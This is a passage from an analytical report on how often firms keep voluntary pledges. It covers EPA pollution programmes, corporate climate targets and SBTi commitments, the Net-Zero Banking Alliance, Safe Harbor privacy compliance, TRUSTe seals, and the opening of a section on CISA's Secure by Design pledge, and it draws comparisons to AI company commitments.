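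The researchers then used the matched plants to separate the effect of joining from the effect of being invited. Among plants that did not join, those that had been invited cut their yearly air emissions by about 708,000 pounds more than those that had not. This suggests that being singled out by the regulator affected even plants that declined the invitation.

Joining seems to have led to smaller extra cuts at plants that had been invited. The paper reports that participants cut 579,000 pounds more than non-participants, but in its model this figure applies to participants that had volunteered uninvited. The sample contains only seven of these. Adding another of the model's terms gives the extra cut from joining for invited plants, about 182,000 pounds. The paper gives no margin of error for that sum.

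The seven volunteers may not have been more willing signatories than the invited participants, although that would fit the other two programmes. The plant ranked 100th in the researchers' data had total toxic releases of only about 183,000 pounds in 2005. Most uninvited plants were smaller, so they could not have cut their emissions by 579,000 pounds.

None of these effects is statistically significant when the researchers measure emissions in logarithms, which capture percentage changes. Measuring in pounds gives the most weight to a few very large plants. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that invited plants cared about their total emissions because those totals had put them on the agency's list. This is possible, but the percentage result is more relevant to a base rate that counts every firm equally.

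Tox-Minus therefore adds little to the evidence on early and late joining, but it gives some reason to track firms that refuse a pledge, since a government's request may change their behavior too. Similarly, a reluctant firm that signs and then improves may be responding to the regulator's attention rather than to its promise.

### Reporting and practice

Two versions of a paper on the Global Compact reached opposite results. The 2018 conference version found that early adopters were more likely to be delisted, which would make the Compact a counterexample, but the version published in 2020 found the opposite. The conference result might still be compatible with those from the pollution programmes, because delisting reflects missed reports, while the studies of the Climate Challenge and 33/50 measured emissions. A late joiner could file every report and change nothing else, and so avoid delisting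 without cutting its emissions.

Evidence from another American programme, WasteWise, makes this explanation less convincing. Griffiths and colleagues describe a study by Delmas and Keller of which members submitted their annual reports on cutting waste. Firms with a committed chief executive were more likely to report, and firms that had joined because it was free were less likely to. Late joiners were also less likely to report, as in the published study of the Compact.

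Missed reports can still be a warning sign about individual firms. In Tox-Minus, all 53 participants supplied information for the first progress report, but only 42 did for the second.

### How far to adjust

The evidence supports a lower estimate for firms that sign late and have made little earlier effort. It doesn't show how much lower, because the studies estimate average changes in emissions, not the share of firms that kept their promises. One can still calculate what different assumptions would imply:

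overall rate = share willing × willing firms' rate + share reluctant × reluctant firms' rate

Suppose half of all signatories to comparable past pledges followed through, and a quarter of all signatories were reluctant, about the share of late joiners in the Climate Challenge sample. If reluctant firms were half as likely to follow through as willing ones, the rates would be 29% for reluctant firms and 57% for willing ones. If no reluctant firm followed through, the rate for willing firms would be 67%. If reluctance made no difference, both rates would be 50%.

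Halving the rate is a reasonable working assumption, but a judgement rather than a measured effect. It is best applied only to firms that show both signs, because the Climate Challenge's late joiners showed both and no study here tests them separately. The ordinary rate should still apply to a firm that joined late only because it was invited late, and to one that signed early under heavy political pressure. The best starting estimate of a late joiner's additionality is zero, since neither the Climate Challenge nor 33/50 showed late joiners doing better than non-participants.

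This adjustment is based on only three schemes, all American environmental programmes without penalties for firms that fell short. The Climate Challenge and 33/50 provide emissions results by date of joining, while WasteWise provides a result on reporting. The Climate Challenge result depends on 21 late joiners, and the 33/50 result comes from a preliminary draft. Magali Delmas co-wrote both the Climate Challenge and WasteWise studies, so the findings are not fully independent.

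## Counting pledges dropped before they fall due: corporate climate targets

A firm that regrets a pledge can drop it years before the deadline, and someone who later counts kept and broken pledges may never learn that it existed. This is a particular problem with corporate climate targets, because the deadlines are often decades away and a firm can change or withdraw its target at any time.

Suppose 100 firms promise in 2020 to halve their emissions by 2030. By 2026, five have announced that they have done it, 20 have dropped the target and 75 are still working towards it. Counting only targets that have been met or missed gives a success rate of 100%, because no firm can miss the deadline before 2030. Counting the dropped targets as failures gives five out of 25, or 20%. That is too pessimistic, because a firm can drop a target in any year but will rarely meet one four years early. The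 final rate could be anywhere from 5% to 80%, depending on how many of the remaining 75 firms meet their targets.

A sound count therefore has to use targets whose deadlines have passed and include all the firms that originally set them, not just those still reporting on them at the end.

### Targets that ended in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, built a sample of this kind from the annual questionnaires of CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which collects data from firms on their emissions and targets. They kept targets that ended in 2020, ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's Scope 1 emissions (from its own operations) or Scope 2 emissions (from the electricity and heat it buys). They left out Scope 3, the emissions of suppliers and customers, which are harder to measure.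 The resulting sample had 1,041 firms.

A target counted as achieved if the firm, in its latest report on it, gave progress as 100% or marked it as achieved, even if that report came before 2020. It counted as failed if the firm was still reporting on it in the 2021 questionnaire, which covered 2020, and had not reached it. It counted as disappeared if the firm had stopped reporting on it before that questionnaire and had not reached it by its last report. For example, a firm might announce a target in 2016, report partial progress for two years and then stop reporting on it.

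Many firms had more than one target. A firm that failed any target counted as failed. A firm that achieved at least one target and failed none counted as achieved, even if others had disappeared. Only firms whose targets had all disappeared went into the third group, so these rules are lenient towards firms that dropped some of their targets.

By these definitions, 633 firms achieved their targets, 88 failed and 320 had targets that disappeared. The success rate depends heavily on how one treats the 320:

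| Treatment of the 320 firms | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 of 721 | 88% |
| Count them all as failures | 633 of 1,041 | 61% |
| Count 37% of them as successes | about 751 of 1,041 | 72% |
| Count them all as successes | 953 of 1,041 | 92% |

Jiang and colleagues compared the disappeared targets that set an absolute level of emissions with what the firms reported for 2020. They found that 63.2% of these firms would have missed their targets, which leaves the 37% that would have met them. They could not check intensity targets, so applying the same share to firms with those targets in the table is an assumption.

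Whether 61% or 72% is the better figure depends on what counts as keeping a pledge. A firm that promised to reach a target and report the result has not kept its pledge if it stopped reporting, so the rate for that promise is 61%. If only the emissions matter, 72% is closer. The 88% is the success rate among firms still reporting at the end, and it is far too high as a forecast for a firm that has just signed.

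Some of the 320 firms may have had a good reason to drop their target. Jiang and colleagues think that some expected to fail and others moved on to more ambitious targets. As a group, the 320 had cut their emissions about as fast as the firms that achieved their targets, but they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the cases, since only 15% of the 320 dropped out in 2020. It may have helped some firms succeed, because lower output usually means lower emissions.

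Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year. The airline had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its carbon emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

A new target can look more ambitious than the one it replaces and still delay the cuts first promised. Suppose a firm with emissions of 100 in 2010 promises to reach 80 by 2020. In 2018 it is still at 95, so it drops that target and promises to reach 50 by 2030. If its emissions then fell in a straight line from 95 to 50, they would be at 87.5 in 2020 and would not reach 80 until 2022. Someone deciding whether to excuse a replaced target should check what emissions the new one implies at the old deadline.

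The targets were not especially demanding, promising an average total cut of about 24%. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu 2023), an earlier draft, puts the average cut at 3% a year, whereas halving emissions in a decade takes 5% of the starting level every year. More ambitious targets were no more likely to fail. The data do not show how far emissions would have fallen without any target, so the 61% does not measure how much the targets themselves reduced emissions.

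It may also be too high for an ordinary firm. The firms reported their own progress, and those with 2020 targets had better environmental records than other firms reporting to CDP. The sample leaves out firms that stopped answering CDP's questionnaire. Jiang and colleagues assume that most of these stopped because of an outside event, such as a takeover, but a firm can also stop because it has nothing good to report.

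Targets disappeared at 34% of firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, against 22% elsewhere. One explanation that Jiang and colleagues offer is that firms under more pressure lose less by dropping a target than by being seen to miss it. Another is that firms elsewhere make weaker claims of success and nobody corrects them. Only two energy firms failed their targets, but 39% had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any industry.

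### Small rewards and no visible penalty

Very little happened to firms that missed their targets, which helps explain why firms drop them. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed. Of these 78, 26 acknowledged the miss, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Twelve firms in the whole sample issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them.

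Journalists also did not cover the targets that had disappeared, though they reported on the results of 48 firms that had achieved their targets and three that had failed.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether firms were penalized for missing their targets. They found no significant movement in share prices or trading volumes when the results became available. Compared with firms that had achieved their targets, those that had failed also saw no significant change in the tone of their environmental news coverage, their overall environmental ratings or, in the United States, the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. The one exception was that failed firms with unambitious targets got lower scores from MSCI, a ratings company. With only 88 failed firms, the tests could have missed a modest penalty but would probably have detected a large one.

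The three firms whose missed targets got press coverage were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. After the headlines, Kraft Heinz's shares fell about 6% and FedEx's about 4%, relative to what movements in the wider market would have predicted. Both firms received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two share price falls are weak evidence, since other news could have caused them, but publicity may well be what makes a missed target harm a firm. All three firms had admitted missing their targets in their own reports, so the coverage gives other firms a reason not to report their failures.

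Firms did get some benefit from announcing a target. In the 2023 draft, Jiang and colleagues estimated that the long-term tone of a firm's environmental coverage improved by 1.3% after it set a target, and that its scores from two ratings providers rose by 2.1% and 3.9%. These gains were small, and share prices did not react. But a firm got the gains at once, and it lost nothing measurable if it later missed or dropped the target.

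Outsiders could have found out the results with some effort, but mostly did not look. Firms with more press coverage of their emissions achieved their targets more often and dropped them less often. Scrutiny may be the reason, or well-known firms may have more staff and money for meeting their targets.

### Commitments that never became targets

A firm can also drop out before it has set a target. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which assesses corporate climate targets, keeps unusually good records of such cases. CDP, the UN Global Compact, the World Resources Institute and the conservation charity WWF founded it in 2015, according to Business Chief's *SBTi Launches New Corporate Net Zero Standard*.

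A firm first commits to setting a science-based target and then has 24 months to submit one. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) validates the target if the emissions cuts are steep enough to fit the goals of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Near-term targets cover the next five to ten years. A net-zero target commits the firm to cutting almost all emissions across its value chain by 2050 at the latest and neutralising the rest. Validation shows that a target is demanding enough on paper, but not that the firm is on course to meet it.

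The best data come from a recruitment campaign that ran from June 2019 to October 2021. Its final report, SBTi's *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024), analyses 971 of the 1,045 firms that joined. By March 2024, 818 of the 971 (84%) had set some kind of science-based target or had one in validation. But of the 590 firms that had promised a net-zero target, only 351 (about 60%) had set one or had one in validation. The SBTi marked the other 239 as "commitment removed".

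In total, 284 firms (29%) lost at least one commitment. The 84% and the 29% add up to more than 100% because many firms set a near-term target but missed the deadline for the net-zero one. The 60% is close to the roughly two thirds in Climate Leaders.

The SBTi also excluded about 75 participants from these figures because they had changed through mergers or similar events, were waiting for rules for their industry, or had silently withdrawn during a grace period. Counting all of them as failures would lower the 84% to 78%. The true figure is probably in between, because some of these firms had no rules to follow.

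The problem was much worse before 2023, because the SBTi deleted firms that missed the deadline from its public list. Anyone calculating a success rate from the list in 2022 would have found firms with targets and firms that still had time to set them, but none that had missed the deadline.

Firms gave several reasons for missing the deadline. The SBTi published its net-zero standard only in October 2021, as the campaign was closing, so most firms had promised to meet a standard that did not yet exist. In a survey of participants, 54% named Scope 3 emissions as a barrier to setting a net-zero target. Some firms had lost track of their commitment when staff left, so it can't have had much influence on them. Others claimed not to have known about their commitment until the final reminders arrived.

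The reminders and the deadline seem to have had some effect, since 9% of firms submitted their targets in the last three months. The SBTi heard back from 62 firms that had not submitted targets, and 92% of them said they still intended to. Yet Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* (2025) found that only 17 of the 239 firms had since had a net-zero target validated, though a few more may have been awaiting validation.

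A company can lose its SBTi commitment and still aim for net zero. Unilever was among the 239, but told Trellis that it still aimed to reach net zero by 2039, using a different definition from the SBTi's. Microsoft, Procter & Gamble and Unilever had also signed the Climate Pledge, which sets a goal of net zero by 2040 and has much looser rules on offsets, meaning payments for emission cuts elsewhere. These firms broke their promise to the SBTi but still had a weaker one, so a count of companies claiming a net-zero goal would miss the change.

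### Progress towards targets not yet due

Many near-term targets run to 2030, so researchers have to judge them partway through. They usually draw a straight line from a firm's starting emissions to its target and check whether its current emissions are above or below that line. Jiang and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found many firms behind schedule by this method, including Giesekam and colleagues (2021), on science-based targets, and Aldy and colleagues (2023). They also cite Ruiz Manuel and Blok (2023), who described the progress of large corporate climate initiatives over the first half-decade as mixed.

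Measuring progress against a straight line can make firms that cut emissions in large steps look worse than they are. A steelmaker that plans to replace its furnace in the eighth year of a ten-year target will look behind schedule for seven years. The same measure can make a firm look on track when it has made the cheap cuts first and has no plan for the rest. Still, being behind schedule is a useful warning. In the 2020 sample, firms that failed and firms whose targets disappeared had both been behind significantly more often than firms that succeeded.

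Another measure is whether emissions fall after a firm adopts a target. Klement's *About those net zero targets* describes a 2026 study by Dietz and Hastreiter of roughly 2,000 large listed firms. The number with long-term net-zero targets rose from about 70 at the end of 2019 to more than 1,200 by the end of 2024. Three years after adoption, emissions were about 15% lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, and also with an effect larger than almost any measured for the older programmes.

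Simple emissions trends look worse. According to The Conference Board's *84% of Big US Companies Have Climate Targets* (2026), 58% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index that had Scope 1 targets reported flat or rising Scope 1 emissions since 2021. The share was 40% for Scope 2 and 62% for Scope 3. Firms do better on Scope 2 partly because they can buy renewable electricity without changing how they operate. The figures look somewhat worse than they should because some businesses were still recovering from the pandemic in 2021. But firms cannot reach net zero with flat or rising emissions, and only 24% of the sustainability executives polled were confident that their company would meet its targets across most categories of emissions.

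According to SBTi data in Cleanfax's *More Companies Committed to Validated Emission Targets*, 9,764 firms had validated targets at the end of 2025, 40% more than a year earlier. About 2,800 of them, or 29%, were therefore added during 2025. By June 2026 the total had passed 11,000, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*. Because so many targets are new, any success rate calculated today would describe only a small group of early adopters, who may well be more committed than the rest.

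The SBTi's rules are also changing. Watson's *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026) describes a shift from judging only how ambitious a target is to recognising the progress that firms report. *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, by the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, explains that firms will have to complete an assessment within 12 months of the end of their target period. Larger firms will also need independent assurance of their figures. If the SBTi enforces this, a firm that stays in the scheme will no longer be able to let its target lapse without an assessment.

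But what counts as failure may become harder to define. Under the new standard, firms pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis", and a firm that falls short can explain the barriers it met and set a new target. An overarching net-zero target is optional. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) warns that validation may no longer separate ambitious targets from those that meet only the most basic requirements. Firms can use the new standard from early 2027 and must use it for any target they submit after 31 January 2028, so results under it are still years away.

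### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Sometimes an entire pledge program closes before its pledges fall due, as the Net-Zero Banking Alliance did. It started in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025) reports that they held more than 40% of global banking assets. Members pledged to bring the emissions linked to their loans and investments to net zero by 2050 and to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

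The alliance began to lose large members in late 2024. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership breached antitrust rules, which forbid competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure* (2025) attributes the first departures to fear of antitrust lawsuits. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 added political pressure, and more banks left after he took office in January 2025. American banks left first, followed by Canadian banks (ESG Dive, 2025).

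The alliance tried to keep its remaining members by asking less of them. In April 2025 it issued more flexible guidance (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025). On 27 August it paused its work and asked members to vote on replacing the alliance with guidelines that any bank could use, according to UNEP FI (2025). The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

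BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left a similar group, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, in January 2025, and the group suspended its activities shortly afterwards. The group survived, but Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reports that in October it stopped asking members to commit to net-zero portfolios by 2050. A firm that belonged throughout would count as a retained member, even though the promise it had made no longer existed.

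The banking alliance's retention rate is zero when measured by membership, but higher when measured by the banks' own targets. *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*, published in March 2025 by the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, found that Wells Fargo had dropped both its 2050 target and its interim targets for 2030. The other five big American banks had left the alliance but kept their targets. However, a bank can leave a 2050 target on its website with very little effort, and there is no longer an alliance to set a minimum standard for it.

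It is harder to tell whether joining ever changed how members lent. An annual report by Sierra Club and other campaign groups shows banks still financing new fossil fuel projects. This makes a dramatic change in lending unlikely, but members might have lent more to such projects if they hadn't joined. A difference-in-differences comparison could test for a smaller effect, but the alliance included so many of the largest banks that a good comparison group would be hard to find.

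The banks faced a legal threat because they belonged to the alliance, whereas some firms sign pledges to forestall a law. The UN had convened the alliance but could not protect its members from American politicians. A forecast for a pledge that runs for decades has to allow for the chance that a later government will be hostile to it.

The banking alliance was clearly a government-convened pledge, and the Business Ambition campaign was one in a looser sense. The UN Global Compact launched the campaign with 20 leaders from charities, civil society and universities, and firms that promised a net-zero target also joined the UN-backed Race to Zero. The SBTi is now an independent charity. Firms appear to have set most of the 2020 targets unilaterally and reported them to CDP. The figures for those targets (61%) and for the campaign's net-zero commitments (60%) are similar, but this doesn't show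 that a convenor makes no difference, because the 2020 targets required firms to cut emissions, while the net-zero commitments only required them to submit a plan.

### Targets weakened or withdrawn by 2026

The share of companies with a climate target can stay the same even when some drop theirs, because others set new ones. Keystone-SDA's *32 Prozent der Konzerne wollen klimaneutral werden* reports MSCI's figures for listed companies worldwide. At the end of 2025, 32% had a target of net zero by 2050, and 60% had some kind of climate target, the same share as a year earlier. The unchanged 60% doesn't show how many companies, if any, dropped their targets during the year.

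A new Harvard database follows individual American companies in the Russell 3000 index from 2000 to 2024. Market Business News' *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* reports that 83% of the companies that had announced an emissions target revised it before the target year. About 42% of the revisions lowered the target's ambition, 15% raised it and 44% left it the same. The number of companies with a climate target fell by 7%, from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 in 2024. This fall is net of any companies that added targets, so the number that dropped them was probably higher.

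A 2025 PwC analysis was much more encouraging. According to DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025*, it covered more than 4,000 firms reporting to CDP and found that 37% had raised their ambition, 47% had kept it the same and only 16% had scaled back.

The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict. The Harvard figures count every revision over a target's life, while the PwC figure counts firms and may cover a much shorter period. If each firm had a 16% chance of scaling back every year, 58% would do so at least once within five years. The samples also differ, since PwC looked only at firms that still report to CDP, and a firm that has lost interest in its target is less likely to report. The Harvard approach is the better guide for pledges with long deadlines because it starts with the firms that announced a target and tracks what they did with it.

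### Estimating the result of a long pledge

Anyone tracking a new pledge should save its exact text and the list of signatories on the day companies sign. Each company then belongs in one of four groups: it met the pledge, missed it, dropped or weakened it, or still has time to meet it. If most companies still have time, reporting the size of all four groups is better than reporting a success rate.

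For a forecast, one can split the problem in two:

success rate = share of pledges not dropped × share of those that firms meet

Firms kept 69% of their 2020 targets in place until they fell due and met 88% of those, so they met 61% overall. They dropped targets almost four times as often as they openly missed them, so an estimate based only on recorded failures would have left out most of the pledges that firms didn't keep.

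The share of targets still in place at the deadline shrinks as the deadline gets further away. The 2020 targets were mostly modest and short-term by today's standards, and firms still dropped almost a third of them. Nobody can yet measure what share of the surviving net-zero targets firms will meet in 2050. If firms dropped only 2% of these targets each year, about 60% would be left after 25 years, and some of the remaining firms would then miss theirs.

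## Privacy and security pledges by technology firms

Researchers could judge the pollution programmes and climate targets by emissions, which can be measured. Technology firms' promises about data and code are harder to check. The companies that accepted the Seoul commitments made similar promises, so the record on earlier privacy and security pledges may be a better guide to their behaviour than a chemical maker's record.

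There are three reasons to expect this. A few large firms dominate many software markets, and Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all signed at Seoul, appear in the cases below. A factory may run the same equipment for twenty years, but a firm can rewrite an online service in weeks, so a privacy policy that was accurate when published can soon be wrong. Outsiders also see little of what happens on a firm's servers, since privacy has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory.

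Outsiders can test some of what firms do. For example, advertising networks have codes that let people opt out of targeted advertising, and anyone can opt out and then check their browser for tracking cookies. However, a network might stop showing targeted advertisements but keep collecting data, and whether that breaks its promise depends on how the code defines opting out.

The comparison with AI companies also has limits. The firms below mostly promised ordinary good practice, such as publishing a policy or getting rid of default passwords, and none promised to hold back its main product. Safe Harbor, the largest scheme here, had 3,246 members, including drug makers and travel companies, and about 60% of them had 250 employees or fewer, according to the European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013). The scheme's average is therefore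 weak evidence about a firm the size of Google.

### Safe Harbor

European law restricts the export of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately, and the United States had no comprehensive privacy law, so the two sides agreed on a compromise called Safe Harbor. In July 2000, the European Commission accepted that seven principles issued by the US Department of Commerce gave adequate protection, which allowed American firms that signed up to them to receive data from Europe. Among other things, the principles required firms to tell people why they collected data, let them refuse its disclosure to third parties, and give them an independent body to complain to.

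Firms certified themselves. Each firm had to follow the principles, say so in a public privacy policy, and declare its compliance to the Department of Commerce every year. Being on the list gave a firm the right to receive data, so it gained little more by changing how it handled the data.

University researchers read the privacy policies of a random 10% of the roughly 400 Safe Harbor members for the European Commission's *The implementation of Commission Decision 520/2000/EC* (2004). A substantial minority had no visible policy, and "relatively few" had one that reflected all seven principles. Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, quotes "less than half" from this review, but the figure does not appear there. Nobody audited what the firms did with the data, since audits are expensive and the Commission could not force firms to accept them. The Commission suggested that the absence of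 complaints might be some indication of compliance. By 2013 it no longer thought the lack of complaints showed that the scheme was working. This seems right, because people rarely complain about uses of their data that they can't see.

Connolly's own study is more useful for a base rate because he checked every entry on the list. He did this for Galexia, a privacy consultancy, in October 2008, when the Department of Commerce was claiming nearly 1,700 certified organisations. He found 1,597 entries, of which only 1,109 were current members. He then removed the members that failed each of a series of tests:

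| Test | Members left | Share of current members |
|---|---|---|
| Current member | 1,109 | 100% |
| No missing or broken privacy policy | 1,052 | 95% |
| Policy mentions Safe Harbor | 925 | 83% |
| Policy names a body that hears disputes | 646 | 58% |
| Consumers can afford that body | 539 | 49% |
| Claims about disputes bodies and privacy seals are true | 505 | 46% |
| Public can read the policy without a password or request | 354 | 32% |
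| No misleading seals or claims of official certification | 348 | 31% |

One of the bodies that failed the affordability test charged between $120 and $1,200 an hour, with a four-hour minimum and a $950 administration fee.

The 348 firms that passed are 31% of current members but 22% of all entries on the list, which include lapsed firms. Which percentage is right depends on why those firms lapsed. A firm that went out of business did not break its pledge, but one that stopped renewing dropped it, as did the firms that stopped reporting on their climate targets. Connolly found both kinds and did not separate them, so the rate lies between 22% and 31%.

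The most debatable test removed 151 firms because reading their policies required a password or a request, so Connolly could not read them. Some of these firms may have joined only to transfer data about their own employees and kept the policy on an internal site, although the European Commission had already said that an internal site was not enough. Counting all 151 as compliant would raise the compliance rate to at most 45% of current members.

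The 31% figure is a rate for meeting part of the text, one of the four levels of follow-through. Connolly tested only the principle on enforcement and dispute resolution, so at most 31% of members met all seven principles. Some of the policies he read were only one to three sentences long. He is a privacy advocate who favours legislation, but most of his tests were yes-or-no questions about public web pages, which left limited room for bias.

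Members' privacy policies later improved. Connolly (2013), in *EU/US Safe Harbor*, reported that over 90% of members had a public privacy policy. More than 30% still did not say who would hear disputes, compared with about half of the listed organisations with a readable policy in 2008. The Department of Commerce had become stricter, partly under pressure from the European Commission. The Department asked 18% of first-time applicants to improve their policies or applications in 2010, and 56% in the first nine months of 2013. These checks probably explain some of the improvement, but they covered written policies and applications, and the European Commission noted that nobody fully evaluated firms' practices.

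Membership figures don't measure compliance either. By December 2011 the department had removed 323 firms from the list, mostly because they had closed, merged or asked to leave. It does not seem to have removed any of them because of a compliance problem it had found.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

Joining Safe Harbor was voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could still take legal action against a firm that joined and broke its word. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act allows the FTC to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Suppose a firm's privacy policy says that customers can refuse to have their data passed on, but the firm passes it on regardless. Even without a law against sharing data, the FTC can argue that the firm deceived its customers.

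Enforcement only works if there is a public statement to compare with the firm's conduct. The European Commission warned in 2004 that the FTC would have no authority to enforce the principles against a member that had not published a commitment to them. The principles were therefore hardest to enforce against the members that had done least. A precise promise also exposes a firm to more risk than a vague one, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording.

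A firm that left the scheme had to keep applying the principles to any data it had received as a member. The FTC also told the European Commission in 2013 that a firm that let its registration lapse would probably still have to honour the Safe Harbor promises in its privacy policy.

The FTC used this power sparingly. It received no complaints in the scheme's first ten years, and brought ten cases between 2009 and 2012. Most were against firms that had let their membership lapse but still claimed to be members. The other three, against Google, Facebook and Myspace, led to settlements that required privacy programmes and 20 years of outside assessments. A firm that breaks a settlement can be fined, even if it could not be fined for breaking the original promise. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over allegations that it had violated an FTC order.

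Enforcement then became more frequent. Kelley Drye's *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions* (2014) describes settlements announced that January with 12 firms over false claims of compliance. The Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges* counts 39 cases over the life of the scheme.

That is small compared with the problem. Connolly counted 206 organisations falsely claiming membership in 2008, 331 in 2010 and 427 in September 2013. Even if all 12 firms in the January 2014 settlements had been on his list, they would have made up only 3% of the 2013 total. Connolly concluded that the earlier cases had done little to reduce false claims. But membership nearly tripled between 2008 and 2013. If every current member also claimed membership publicly, the false share of all claims fell from about 16% to 12%, so the trend is slightly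 better than the raw counts suggest.

The cases are little evidence of how often members misused data, because the FTC mostly pursued false claims of membership, which it could check against a list. A typical member was very unlikely to face a case over how it handled data. The risk was higher for a large firm, especially one already under an FTC order.

### The end of Safe Harbor and its successors

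The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its 2016 replacement, the Privacy Shield, in 2020. The court's main concern was American intelligence agencies' access to Europeans' data, which firms could not have fixed by keeping their promises. As with the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, the end of these schemes is poor evidence about their members' conduct.

The FTC's first three Privacy Shield cases again concerned firms that had falsely claimed to take part. MLex's *Trans-Atlantic criticism of US Privacy Shield enforcement could prompt changes* found few cases against large listed companies for substantive violations of the principles.

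The current successor, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It was still in force in 2026, but under legal challenge. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. The court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*), and Latombe appealed the following month. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) reported that judges were expected to hear the appeal at the end of 2026 at the earliest.

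The American side of the arrangement has also weakened. *Third Time's the Charm?* (Satish, 2026) reports that three of the five members of the board that oversees the framework's safeguards were removed in January 2025, leaving it without the quorum it needs to act. The US Supreme Court then ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC need not be independent. The privacy campaign group noyb sees major implications for the framework (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026), but the officials in charge on both sides disagree (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Whoever is right about the law, a promise that depends on one regulator for enforcement may weaken when control of that regulator changes.

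### The TRUSTe privacy seal

Private organisations also certified privacy practices. TRUSTe, the best known, charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display its seal, and relied mainly on the websites' own accounts of their practices. In 1999, the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared sites with the seal to sites without it. His data came from SiteAdvisor, a firm on whose advisory board he served. SiteAdvisor's automated systems entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. They also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. A site that did badly on tests like these counted as untrustworthy.

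Edelman's sample was about half a million of the most popular sites. Of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one, which is a clear case of adverse selection. Without that comparison, the 94.6% of sealed sites that were trustworthy would look like an excellent result for any pledge.

One objection is that sites with the seal tend to be more complex, which gives them more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The gap narrowed, but sites with the seal were still significantly less likely to be trustworthy than sites without it.

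These rates describe what sites did and don't show how many broke TRUSTe's rules. The rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send, for example. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partners' offers. Its privacy policy allowed it to share email addresses, and a tester who gave it one received 485 messages a week. A site like this could follow the rules and still do what most visitors would have expected the seal to rule out.

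The rates also do not show whether certification changed anyone's behaviour. In a reply to Edelman's early results, TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Both accounts could be true if the sites that applied were worse to begin with and TRUSTe improved them.

TRUSTe's record after certification is harder to defend. Edelman reports that TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and required no changes in response. He also cites a separate count of two certificates revoked in ten years. In 2004, TRUSTe investigated and cleared a company called Gratis Internet. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

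Edelman also looked at earlier membership lists and found that 2.2% of the sites with the seal in January 1999 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of those with it in January 2006. These figures are lower than the 5.4% above, probably because they were not limited to popular sites. The rise fits the evidence from the pollution programmes that later joiners are less committed, but Edelman had to judge every site by its recent behaviour because he could not observe how the 1999 members had behaved in 1999.

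A rival seal programme, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 sites (1.0%) were untrustworthy. Edelman credits the stricter checks, which is plausible, but three failures are too few to show that its sites were better than the 2.5% norm. Among complex sites, his estimate for BBBOnLine is negative, though not statistically significant. BBBOnLine also struggled with a backlog of applicants and later closed to new ones. Close checking may improve a scheme's membership, but it is slow and expensive for the certifier.

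### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched a pledge for software makers. It is one of the closest precedents for the Seoul AI commitments, because a government agency convened it in the same month and large technology firms signed it. GovCIO Media's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA’s Secure-by-Design Pledge* counted 68 signatories at the launch, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, later reported 248.

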